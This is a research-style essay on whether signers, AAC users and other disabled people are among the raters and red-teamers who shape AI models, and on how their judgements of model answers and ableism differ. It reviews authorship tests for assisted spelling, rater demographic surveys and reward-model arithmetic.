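In *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues found three interview studies that treated messages produced through facilitated communication as participants' views without first testing who wrote them. An AI developer who collected ratings this way could end up with a dataset of facilitators' opinions labelled as those of nonspeaking people.

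### Newer spelling methods

In the Rapid Prompting Method (RPM) and Spelling to Communicate, the helper usually holds a letterboard and gives prompts but does not guide the speller's hand. The helper could still influence the message, for example by moving the board slightly.

There is much less evidence on these methods. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026) found no study that met its standard for testing authorship. Its search turned up 5,856 studies that mention the methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. A journal had planned to publish a test of one mother and son in 2018, but the mother withdrew her consent, saying her identity had been compromised. The test's abstract reports no evidence of authentic communication, though a single pair cannot settle the question for everyone else.

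Professional bodies mostly oppose the newer methods too, but on different grounds. *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, a statement the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted in May 2026, cites considerable evidence that facilitators write FC messages. For RPM, it cites a lack of evidence that the method works and similar concerns about authorship. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* (2018) also recommends against RPM. However, the Autism National Committee's *Right to Communicate for People with Limited or No Speech* (2023) accepts all these methods, including FC, as valid.

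The defenders' best-known evidence is *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (Jaswal, Wayne and Golino, 2020). Nine experienced letterboard users wore eye-tracking glasses while a familiar assistant read them an article and asked 24 questions. The participants pointed to about one letter a second, and 94 per cent of the letters were correct for the word they were spelling. On average, they looked at 71 per cent of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second ahead.

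Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues could not work this fast. For each letter, the assistant would have to signal one of 26 options, and the speller would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it. Like fluent typists, the participants also paused longer before new words and were quicker with common pairs of letters.

This is good evidence against the idea that the assistant picked every letter, but much weaker evidence about who chose the words. Someone who knows English spelling could finish "sunflower" after a cue for the first few letters, and the results for common letter pairs suggest that the participants knew some spelling. A pause before a new word could mean that the speller was planning it or waiting for a cue. The assistant also knew the article and the questions, and sometimes said a word aloud before the participant had finished it. Jaswal and colleagues see this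 as ordinary conversational influence, and they don't claim that every nonspeaking autistic person can learn to use a letterboard. Beals (2021) rejects their main conclusion in *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication*.

They also object to message-passing tests, because speaking children get years of practice at telling adults things the adults don't know, while letterboard training focuses on things the assistant already knows. This could explain some failures. But telling people what they don't know is one of the main uses of language, and it is what a developer wants from a rater. If someone can't yet do it with a letterboard, the developer can't tell whose judgement it is getting.

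### Testing authorship without silencing people

Accepting every spelled message risks attributing a mother's opinions to her son, while rejecting them all may silence someone who is choosing the words and has no other way to express them. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) criticises ASHA for risking that silencing, and says that ASHA did not work closely with nonspeaking people before adopting its policy. ASAN wants professionals to assess which support suits each person.

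The question of whose words they are already affects public decisions. KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* describes a US federal autism panel that voted in favor of government funding for training in assisted spelling. The member who proposed this spells on a keyboard that her mother holds.

Independent typing is the clearest way to settle who is writing. If nobody holds the board or gives cues, the helper can't be writing the messages. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* defends FC partly by arguing that facilitators were always meant to withdraw physical support as the typist improved. Some people do reach independence. Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026) reports that Soma Mukhopadhyay, who created RPM, taught her son to write and type independently. But a person's independent typing doesn't show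 who wrote their earlier messages, or that other people taught the same way wrote theirs.

Other tests examine how a person types. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a single case in which researchers measured movement, and *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* relies on differences in writing style. Style is weak evidence on its own, because a helper could unknowingly write in a different voice for each person.

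When someone still needs a helper, a blinded test remains the most direct way to check whose words they are. Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues want more research on assisted typing but, according to The Transmitter, not more message-passing studies. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited their commentary, thinks such tests are reasonable if they include enough people to show that a method works for some and not for others.

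A developer could adapt the test to preference ratings, which require only a choice. The person could be shown 20 pairs of short answers, each with one obviously wrong answer, while the helper can't see or hear the answers. Someone guessing would get about 10 right on average and would have only about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more. A good score would be strong evidence that the person was choosing, but a bad score would be harder to interpret, because the answers might have been too difficult or the person too anxious. Even a good score would not prove that the person was the author of a long written explanation, because the helper has many more chances to influence the wording.

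### People who do not use words or symbols

Some people do not communicate in words, so others have to interpret their behaviour. If a man turns away from one drink and reaches for another, and does the same when the cups change places, his carer can reasonably infer which he prefers. But the carer cannot tell from this behaviour which of two chatbot answers about disability benefits is better. If his sister rates those answers for him, the rating is hers, though her knowledge of his life may make it valuable.

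Developers should also not assume that everyone has fluent English in mind and only lacks a way to express it. Griffiths and colleagues note the objection that this belief in an "intact mind" devalues people with severe intellectual disabilities as they are.

Researchers can use blinding here too. They could film a woman while her carer plays different pieces of music, then show the film without sound to relatives who don't know which piece was playing. If the relatives agree about when she was enjoying herself, and those times match the same pieces on different days, she probably likes those pieces. If they agree only when they can hear the music, they may be reporting what they expect her to like.

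## Who rates and red-teams AI models, and are these groups among them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published surveys of some of the people who rated or red-teamed their models. OpenAI's results for InstructGPT do not cover disability. Anthropic found nobody with a hearing difficulty among the red-teamers who answered its survey. A later Google DeepMind team included about nine people with a hearing disability and eleven with a communication disability, but the published figures do not show whether any of them signed or used AAC. These surveys date from 2022 to 2024, and the mix of raters and red-teamers may be different now.

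### What developers asked

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how these contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability or language.

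OpenAI told its contractors to flag requests for content that denigrated a "protected class". The instruction sheet's list of these classes, quoted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024), includes "physical or mental disability". But OpenAI's survey results can't show whether any of the raters were disabled. OpenAI researchers had already argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect.

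For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to try to make a chatbot say something bad. It also asked them about disability in a survey. Of the 115 who answered, 106 reported no disability and none reported a hearing difficulty. The other options were difficulties with vision, cognition, mobility and self-care, and "other", which two people chose. A nonspeaking person with no other disability would have had to choose "other".

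*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind red team of 313 people, also in the United States, recruited with diversity in mind. Its list of disabilities includes hearing and communication. But "hearing" can mean a Deaf signer or someone who wears a hearing aid and has never signed, and "communication" can mean someone who stammers or someone who uses a speech device.

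Google's survey for *LaMDA* (2022), an early chatbot, offered useful categories, including "Hard of hearing/D/deaf" and "speech difficulty". But the published table for the people who collected conversations combines these with blindness, mental health difficulties and several others in one row, which accounts for 12 per cent of the group. Readers therefore can't tell whether any of them were deaf, though Google may know.

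| Pool | People | Answered the survey | Hearing | Speech or communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT raters (2022) | about 40 | 19 | not in the results | not in the results |
| Anthropic red team (2022) | 324 | 115 | 0 | no such option |
| LaMDA conversation collectors (2022) | 126 | most | merged with other disabilities | merged with other disabilities |
| Google DeepMind red team (2024) | 313 | about 90% | 2.9% | 3.5% |

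Only Anthropic's count of zero people with hearing difficulties is evidence that a group was missing, and it covers only the 115 red-teamers who replied. If hearing difficulties had been as common among them as in Google DeepMind's team, the chance of finding none would have been about 3 per cent. Hearing difficulties were therefore probably less common among Anthropic's respondents, unless the two questions were worded differently enough to change people's answers. The other 209 red-teamers may have included some people with hearing difficulties. A Deaf person who sees herself as a member of a linguistic minority might also report no disability.

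The published results for InstructGPT, Anthropic's red team and Google DeepMind's red team don't include a question about which languages participants use, and a question about hearing is a poor substitute for one about language.

Developers have good reason to be careful with this information, because a table listing one Deaf man aged 55 to 64 could identify him to his colleagues. Google says it reported demographics subject to privacy considerations. Anthropic kept its survey anonymous, but this meant it could not link red-teamers' answers to their attacks. Even if a signer had taken part, nobody could have checked whether she found problems that the others missed.

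Such surveys may also be unusual. Weidinger and colleagues write that very few red-teaming reports document who the annotators were, and they suspect that teams that did not try to recruit a diverse group are even less representative than the teams that published figures.

### The odds of finding a signer by chance

A developer could recruit perfectly fairly and still end up without a signer. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of Americans mainly sign, which is roughly what the 1974 estimate of 500,000 ASL users comes to as a share of today's population. The chance that a random pool of n Americans contains no signer is:

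chance of none = (1 − 0.0015)^n

A pool of 40 people, the size of InstructGPT's, has a 94 per cent chance of including no signers. The chance is 63 per cent for 313 people and still 22 per cent for 1,000. A developer would need about 2,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one signer, and would then expect only three.

The chance that a pool includes an AAC user depends on who counts as one. RERC on AAC estimates that 5 million Americans cannot rely on speech alone. They are about 1.5 per cent of the population, so a random pool of 40 people would have a 55 per cent chance of including none of them. But RERC on AAC also says that only a tenth of adults with disabilities who need AAC have access to it. If the same share applies to the 5 million, AAC users are about as rare as signers.

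A small part of the pool often does most of the work. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 red-teamers produced some 80 per cent of its 38,961 attacks. They averaged over 600 attacks each, and the others fewer than 30. If 50 Americans were picked at random, there would be a 93 per cent chance that none of them mainly signs.

Anthropic's early preference data came from a small group too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the company regularly sent its most important tasks to around 30 selected workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the group's weekly comparisons, so around 15 people may have made most of them in a typical week.

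None of these pools was a random sample of Americans. Only 17 per cent of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey were American, while 22 per cent were Filipino and 22 per cent Bangladeshi. People also choose whether to do this work, which could raise or lower the odds that a pool includes people from these groups. Rating text from home might appeal to a Deaf person who writes English well and is tired of workplaces that rely on speech, but it would appeal much less to someone who finds written English hard or types with their eyes.

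### What keeps people out

The barriers described here are mostly inferred from how developers set up the work. The papers don't report how many signers or AAC users applied, gave up or failed a screening test.

The most obvious barrier is English. More than 96 per cent of InstructGPT's data was in English, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99 per cent or higher. Raters had to read long instructions on how to trade off helpfulness, truth and harm. For example, they had to prefer a more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. A Deaf lawyer would have no trouble with this, but someone who reads English as a second language might misapply the rule even if she has a clear view on which answer is better.

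People who sign or select symbols also cannot give their reasons in signs or symbols. Google DeepMind's red-teamers typed their side of each conversation, and its annotators explained their decisions in writing, ideally in three to five sentences. A signer could judge an answer well and still lose much of her reasoning when writing it in English. If the developer lets her sign to an interpreter instead, the interpreter chooses some of the wording.

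**Screening** is harder to assess. OpenAI asked candidates to mark sensitive content in a set of texts and to rank a set of model answers, then compared their choices with those of its own researchers. It aimed for about 75 per cent agreement on each task. If one text advised parents to stop their deaf child from signing so that the child would learn to speak, a researcher who knew nothing about language deprivation might see ordinary medical advice. A Deaf candidate who marked the text as offensive would then score lower because she knew more than the researcher.

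She would not fail over one such disagreement, since the cutoff allowed disagreement on a quarter of the items and OpenAI did not apply it rigidly. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, and her answer could have helped her. It added this question partly because it could not legally choose contractors by demographic group.

Some evidence also suggests that the screening did not make raters unusually alike. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, against 72.6 per cent for the screened group. If screening had removed everyone with unusual views, the screened group should have agreed more. However, both groups came through the same companies, so comparing them can't show who never applied to those companies.

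Developers may also filter out raters after the work is done. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the people whose answers were most inconsistent from two collections of human ratings. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They don't look at disability, and they have good reasons for removing answers that are close to random, but their result shows that a quality filter can change a lot of labels.

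Such a filter could wrongly remove signers and AAC users. Raters will look inconsistent if they interpret the same question differently on different days, or if their eye tracker sometimes selects the neighbouring button. Before removing these raters, a developer would need to check whether clearer instructions or a better interface made their answers more consistent.

**Time and pay** matter most for slow typists. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk red-teamers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. It found that they could finish at least two sets an hour, and so earn at least California's minimum wage of $15. If each conversation needs four messages of 15 words, a set takes 300 words. An AAC user who composes 5 words a minute would spend an hour on the typing alone and earn half as much per hour as her colleagues. At 2 words a minute, the typing would take two and a half hours,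 and she would earn less than $4 an hour.

Anthropic adjusted its rates for tasks that took longer, for example because a model was slow to reply. That doesn't help when the delay comes from the worker. Google DeepMind instead paid people for the time they spent, so that they had no reason to rush. The developer then bears the cost of slow typing, and might be tempted to invite fast typists back more often.

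Some of the work is short enough to be realistic at AAC speeds. The answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens, or perhaps 65 words. An answer of that length would take about 13 minutes to type at 5 words a minute. This would be expensive, but a developer that wanted a few hundred answers from AAC users could plausibly pay for it.

Ranking needs no typing, but it can still be laborious. InstructGPT's raters compared between four and nine answers per prompt, and OpenAI's forms asked for up to a dozen ratings per answer. Nine answers could therefore require over 100 selections before the ranking starts. An eye-gaze user who needs a second for each selection would spend nearly two minutes on them, plus reading time. The reward model's training data contained about 33,000 prompts, or more than 800 per contractor. Showing two answers at a time and asking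 only which is better would make the job much easier, though each session would produce less data.

The same pipeline can also lose messages from AAC users and signers who are not raters. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and OpenAI told them to skip any prompt whose purpose was very unclear. That rule is sensible for gibberish, but a rater who has never met an AAC user may also skip an AAC user's message such as "sister hospital". OpenAI acknowledged that raters might misjudge what a user wanted.

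### When disabled people do the rating and testing

Researchers who tried to recruit disabled raters have found many, including deaf people. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), 130 disabled people in the United States rated text for toxicity and ableism, and another 40 evaluated an AI's ratings. Of these 170 people, 26 were deaf or hard of hearing, about five times the share on Google DeepMind's red team. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), 108 disabled people compared human and AI annotations of ableist language, and the paper lists 23 of them as having a hearing impairment.

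It is much less clear whether these studies reached signers. All 170 participants in the first study reported native English fluency. Some Deaf people who grew up with both ASL and English would report this, but many whose first language is ASL would not. Participants in the second study filled in an online questionnaire whose list of disabilities has no category for speech or communication. Both studies were also about ableism, so they provide little evidence of how deaf people would rate an ordinary answer about tax or cooking.

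Disabled people more often supply data than judge it. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) describes this as a gap in projects that were supposed to put disabled people first, because they record disabled people but leave the labelling and model design to others. One of its examples of data that came directly from disabled communities is ASL Citizen, the collection of single signs. In the paper's own project, people who stutter helped write the rules for labelling stuttered speech.

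Red-teaming is beginning to change in the same way. *DisaBench* (2026) presents a set of tests for disability-related harms, developed with over 100 disabled people in five workshops. Each of its 175 prompts went to three language models. Two annotators marked each of the 525 answers as harmful or safe without knowing which model had written it. The annotators had personal experience of disability and professional experience in red-teaming, accessibility or inclusive design. They could skip categories of material they found upsetting.

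However, there were only four of them, and their listed experience covers mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but not deafness or AAC. All the prompts are in English. GPT-4o drafted about 15 per cent of them by changing the disability in an existing prompt, and a disability specialist then revised each draft. This is a quick way to cover more disabilities, but it is likely to miss harms specific to one of them. For example, changing "wheelchair user" to "Deaf person" in a prompt about ramps will not lead anyone to ask what happens when an interpreter fails to turn up.

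*DisaBench* usefully includes 81 ordinary questions among its 175 prompts, with no attempt to provoke the model. Most red-teaming concentrates on provocation. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from three red-teaming projects by topic, along with real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30 per cent of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 2 per cent of the conversations in each red-teaming project.

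The flagged conversations came only from users who complained, and the comparison doesn't show how serious the problems were. Still, it suggests that red-teamers pay much less attention to ordinary bad advice than users do. Many of the harms signers and AAC users might face would probably be of this kind. Suppose a Deaf man asks how to prepare for a hospital appointment, and the model suggests he bring his hearing daughter to interpret. His question isn't an attack on the model, and a hearing red-teamer might think the answer was fine.

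It is not certain that red-teamers are better at finding harms to their own group. Google DeepMind assigned half of its attacks on racial and gender groups to people from the group in question and half to outsiders, and found no significant difference in how often they succeeded. But it told both sets of people which group to target and which rule to make the model break, so the result doesn't show whether insiders would think of attacks that outsiders would miss. Finding such attacks is the main reason to want Deaf or nonspeaking red-teamers. Disabled people were not among the groups that the red-teamers were told to target.

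### How much a small minority can change a reward model

Suppose a developer overcomes these barriers and recruits signers in proportion to their numbers. Their votes would still make little difference to a typical reward model. Developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

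Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. During training, the developer adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. For a single pair of answers, this gives:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of raters who chose A. Say A is a long, fluent answer and B is a short one in plain English. If everyone chooses A four times in five, p is 0.8 and the gap is ln 4, or 1.39. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the raters always choose B. Then p is 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.792, and the gap is 1.34.

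| Raters who always choose B | Votes for A | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 1% | 79.2% | 1.34 |
| 2.5%, or one rater in 40 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 10% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |

The dissenters would have to make up more than 37.5 per cent of the pool for the reward model to score their answer higher. These numbers are for a pool in which every rater does the same amount of work and the minority disagrees as strongly as possible. Real differences between groups are probably smaller, which would make the effect smaller still.

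Further training turns a preference for A into something close to a rule. The developer rewards the main model for high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty if it moves too far from its starting point. In InstructGPT, the weight of this penalty was 0.02. If training continued to its theoretical optimum, the odds of the model giving A over B would be multiplied by e^(gap/0.02), which is about e^69 without the dissenters and e^67 with them. Real training stops long before this point, but it pushes the model towards A in both cases, and the 1 per cent who always want B would almost never get it.

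Any small minority of raters can have its preferences ignored, whether or not its members are disabled, and often this is harmless. If 1 per cent of raters prefer the American spelling of "colour", ignoring them does little damage. It matters more when a short answer is the only kind a person can comfortably read.

The calculation also assumes that everyone rates the same prompts. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to score B higher for one kind of question and A higher for the rest. If signers make up 1 per cent of a pool but give 40 per cent of the ratings on questions about interpreters, they could change which answer the model scores higher on that subject, but not on questions about tax, where a signer's prompt may look like anyone else's.

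### When a model does the rating

Human ratings are used to train models that rate answers automatically. In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming, crowdworkers chose the less harmful of two answers, and Anthropic deliberately let them decide what "harmful" meant. It then trained a model on their choices. In one version of the chatbot, this model scored 16 possible answers and kept the two it rated least harmful. The model therefore applied the crowdworkers' idea of harm to far more answers than they had read.

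Developers have since found ways to train models with fewer human ratings. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a guide last updated in November 2026, describes learning from human preferences as only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Another part rewards the model for answers that a program can verify, as with much mathematics and code, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. Lambert also covers using language models as judges, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model applies to answers to a particular prompt.

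It is hard to say how far AI feedback has replaced human raters because, as Lambert notes, large companies often keep their leading research hidden. The guide includes a section on balancing AI and human feedback, which suggests that many developers use both. Human preferences seem to matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to define. Signers and AAC users may also have the most to add here, since a program can't check whether an explanation is easy to follow in a second language.

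AI feedback removes several of the barriers to taking part. Long instructions are not an obstacle for a model, and nobody has to type hundreds of messages for $8 a set. But a model trained on earlier raters' judgements can further reduce a small minority's influence. In the example above, 79.2 per cent of the votes went to A. An AI judge that always picks the answer it predicts most people would prefer would choose A every time, and the new data would not reflect the remaining votes.

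Developers can also give the judge written principles. González Barman and colleagues argue that this leaves much the same problem, because somebody still has to decide whose views go into them. That seems right, but helping to write a principle can give one person more influence than rating answers does. A signer who is one of 1,000 raters has a thousandth of the votes. If she helps write a rule that an answer about a hospital visit should not tell a Deaf patient to rely on a relative to interpret, the judge can apply it to every such answer. The judge could misinterpret the rule, so someone who knows the subject would have to check how it is applied.

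Ordinary users also rate answers after release, and ChatGPT sometimes asks them to choose between two. González Barman and colleagues think these users give much more diverse feedback than InstructGPT's 40 contractors could, though they expect it to overrepresent people who are young, well educated or keen to give feedback. So many people use these models that some signers and AAC users have almost certainly taken part. But developers cannot tell from a thumbs down whether the answer was wrong, too long or too hard to read, and explaining the rating takes the most effort for people who type slowly.

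## Do signers and disabled people judge model answers differently?

Leaving signers and AAC users out of a rater pool biases a model only if they would have rated its answers differently from the people in the pool. Direct evidence of a difference exists for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. Disabled raters scored ableist comments about one point out of ten worse than non-disabled raters did, but the two groups gave almost identical scores to comments that weren't ableist. Deaf chatbot users in a survey also complained about chatbots' tone and handling of Deaf culture, but the survey did not ask hearing people the same questions. None of this research shows whether signers or AAC users would rate an answer about tax or cooking differently.

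### What deaf people think of chatbots

Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, surveyed 80 deaf and hard of hearing adults in the United States and interviewed 11, two of whom had also taken the survey. ASL was the main language of 52 respondents and English of 22. The survey was available in both languages, and respondents could answer the open questions in signed videos.

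Sixty-eight of the 80 respondents had used a text chatbot. Of these users, 56 per cent said it made their written English more fluent, and 59 per cent were satisfied with its help. Ten said they felt anxious at least once a week when writing to hearing people without a chatbot, compared with four when they had one. One respondent had spent 15 years away from their hearing family because of communication problems. After returning, they typed out what they felt, had ChatGPT reword it, and reported less conflict.

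People whose main language was ASL seemed to benefit more from a chatbot than those who mainly used English. The ASL group's average comfort with written English, on a five-point scale, rose from 3.6 without the chatbot to 4.0 with it, while the English group's fell from 4.6 to 4.5. But the English group started near the top of the scale and had little room to rise, and the change across all users was not statistically significant.

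The most common difficulty, reported by 30 of the 68 users, was writing good prompts in English. Fifteen mentioned limited support for signed languages, and seven found the answers hard to understand. One respondent suggested asking the model to reply in ASL word order, but a typical rater would probably mark down such a reply as broken English.

Some complaints were about style. Participants thought the chatbots' professional writing style came from "white hearing culture", and one disliked stock phrases such as "I hope this email finds you well". Yet the same person used ChatGPT to sound more polite when raising access problems with supervisors. If a developer asked this person which of two emails was better, the answer could depend on who would read the email. A reward model could learn this distinction only if its training prompts specified the reader.

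Another participant asked two chatbots what "dumb" means. Copilot answered "silly, foolish" and made a joke of it. ChatGPT added that the word once meant unable to speak and that this use is now offensive. The participant noted that Copilot had left this out, and Huffman and colleagues argue that chatbots should explain it because the phrase "deaf and dumb" is part of Deaf history. A hearing rater might well have chosen the shorter answer. ChatGPT also recommended "mute" as a more appropriate term, but many Deaf people find that offensive too, and a rater who didn't know this would have no reason to mark the answer down.

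These examples show what some deaf people want, but they don't show that hearing people want something different. Many hearing people also use chatbots to polish emails and find the results stilted, and people who write English as a second language may value the same help for the same reasons. Huffman and colleagues recruited largely through a university and Deaf networks, so their sample may underrepresent people with little education or little contact with other Deaf people.

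### Harms that people don't call toxic

For *I wouldn’t say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned an early chatbot about disability. Twenty were blind, 12 were hard of hearing and two were deaf. Ten said other people had difficulty understanding their speech, and one identified as "non-verbal". The paper does not break down its results by disability.

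The groups began with prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task". In one reply, a man in a wheelchair could not cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought two new legs. In a third, Tom's friends told him he couldn't play basketball because he was in a wheelchair. Participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is a well-established sport.

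Participants recognised familiar stereotypes in these stories, where disabled people were passive, wanted to be "fixed", or existed to inspire everyone else (which many disabled people call "inspiration porn"). But they rarely called the stories toxic or offensive, and more often said that a story was simplistic, inaccurate or unhelpful without being offensive. They proposed 33 other terms for rating answers, including "dehumanizing", "assumptive" and "violation of autonomy".

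The wording of a rating form could hide differences between disabled and non-disabled raters. If a form asks only whether an answer is toxic, both may tick "no", even though the disabled rater has noticed a problem that the other missed. Raters' expectations could also hide differences. Some participants made allowances for the chatbot because, as one put it, "it's AI, you know?"

The focus groups included only disabled people, and non-disabled people might also have found the little girl's feat ridiculous. Current models write much better stories, so these examples are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs now.

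### Disabled and non-disabled raters compared

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* does include a non-disabled group. The researchers collected 200 social media comments, of which 175 were ableist and 25 were not. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate comments from 1 to 10 for ableism and for toxicity. These are the average scores:

| Rater | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments | Toxicity of ableist comments |
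|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 | 7.07 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 | 6.01 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 | 6.28 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 | 6.50 |
| Llama | 7.34 | 3.21 | 6.91 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 | 5.32 |

The two groups' ratings of how ableist the comments were differed by 0.96 points for ableist comments and 0.02 points for the others. The effect size for the ableist comments was r = 0.29, where 0 means no difference and researchers conventionally call 0.3 a medium effect.

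The effect of a gap like this on a model depends on how the developer uses the ratings. Suppose disabled raters score every ableist sentence one point higher, meaning worse, than other raters do. If other raters gave two ableist answers 4 and 6, disabled raters would give them 5 and 7 and still prefer the first. The preference data and the reward model trained on it would be the same. But a filter that blocks anything scoring above 6.5 would block the average ableist comment if disabled people supplied the ratings, and let it through if non-disabled people did.

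Preference data changes only if the groups rank answers differently, and average scores can't show whether they do. Disabled people and models clearly rank some comments differently, especially comments that sound kind. Disabled people gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67 for toxicity, far above their average for ableist comments, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80, far below its own average. The reverse happened with a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism. Claude scored it 6.6 for ableism, but disabled people scored it 1.33 because the comment objected to the slur.

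Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. Many found them vague, clinical or preachy, and one described them as "condemnation with no explanation". One comment told a person with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, that they wouldn't succeed in science. GPT-4's explanation was that this is discouraging and reinforces stereotypes. A disabled participant's explanation added that plenty of people with dyscalculia do succeed, and that the question should be what support they need.

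Disabled people were sometimes more lenient than the models. One comment was a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair forever. Gemini called it "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant thought people who say this may just not realise that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. Non-disabled people did not review the models' explanations, so they may dislike the preachy tone just as much.

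All of these ratings concern comments written by people. *DisaBench* offers a rough comparison for answers written by models. Pairs of annotators with personal experience of disability disagreed about 143 of its 525 answers, and a fifth person without that experience settled those cases. One annotator in each pair had called the disputed answer harmful, so half of their labels were "harmful". The fifth person called 57 of the disputed answers (40 per cent) harmful. This fits the idea that outsiders notice less harm, but the gap is small and depends on one person's judgement.

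### Newer models and another country

*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) tested newer models on 100 of the same comments. It compared the models' ratings with those of 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India, this time on a scale from 0 to 10.

In the earlier study, Gemini rated ableist comments well below disabled people's scores. Its newer version rated them well above, giving them 9.32 for ableism, against 6.47 from disabled Americans and 6.97 from disabled Indians. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama also scored the comments higher than both groups did, but GPT-4, Claude and Llama had already averaged above disabled people's scores in the earlier study. The scale and the set of comments were slightly different, so the exact size of Gemini's shift is uncertain. A developer who had corrected the old Gemini's scores upwards and kept the correction for the new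 version would have moved its scores further from disabled people's.

*DisaBench* ran two simple moderation tools on its models' answers. One flagged only 1 per cent of the answers that the annotators had judged harmful, and the other flagged 2 per cent.

Disabled people in the two countries also disagreed. Indian participants rated ableist comments half a point higher for ableism than Americans did, and the other comments 1.3 points higher. The 1.3-point gap is larger than the gap between disabled and non-disabled people in the earlier study, though the two studies used different scales. The correlation between the two countries' ableism ratings was 0.55, where 1 would mean that they ranked the comments in the same order. So the two groups often disagreed about which of two comments was more ableist, as well as about how ableist both were.

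Their reasons differed too. Indian participants paid more attention to the speaker's intent and the relationship between the people involved, and they often wanted to educate the speaker. They rarely used the idea of inspiration porn, which the American models used often. All eight models in the study, including four developed in India, were more tolerant of ableism in Hindi than in English. An American panel of disabled raters might therefore improve a model for Americans while making its explanations less convincing in India. Forty-five people are too few to represent disabled Indians, but they are enough to show that a panel from one country can't replace a panel from another.

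### When disabled people prefer the model's answer

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* provides some evidence that disabled people's judgements may not differ much from a model's. In the first part of the study, 110 disabled people looked for ableism in short stories that GPT-4o wrote about someone with their own type of disability. They marked the ableist phrases, explained the problem and rewrote the sentences. The researchers combined the participants' comments into one set of notes per story and had GPT-4o write a separate set.

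Just over 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets, believing that both came from AI. They agreed with each set about 72 per cent of the time. Overall, 44 per cent preferred the AI's notes, 23 per cent preferred the people's, and the rest had no preference.

This result challenges the assumption that disabled people will reject a model's view of disability, but it may have more to do with presentation than with judgement. The AI's notes had a consistent layout with short bullet points, while the people's notes ended in essay-like prose. The researchers also told the first group to write like a spell checker and leave out personal stories, and used GPT-4o to draft the combined version before editing it. Both steps could have removed some of what made the human notes distinctive, though readers still valued the emotional depth and cultural knowledge in those notes.

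In six of the seven disability groups, readers rated the people's notes slightly higher than the AI's for finding ableist phrases. They rated the AI's notes slightly higher for rewriting the phrases, also in six of the seven groups. These differences were not statistically significant overall, but they suggest that people might find the phrases and models might rewrite them. The example of "mute" fits this division, since a model's skill at rewording is only useful once a rater knows that the word is a problem.

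Everyone in both parts had a university degree and some training or coursework on disability or diversity. People with less formal education might have preferred different notes, especially if written English was their second language.

### How much people in the same group disagree

In *DisaBench*, pairs of annotators agreed on only 73 per cent of answers. Much of that agreement could have been luck, because they labelled about three quarters of the answers safe. Two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 61 per cent of the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

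kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

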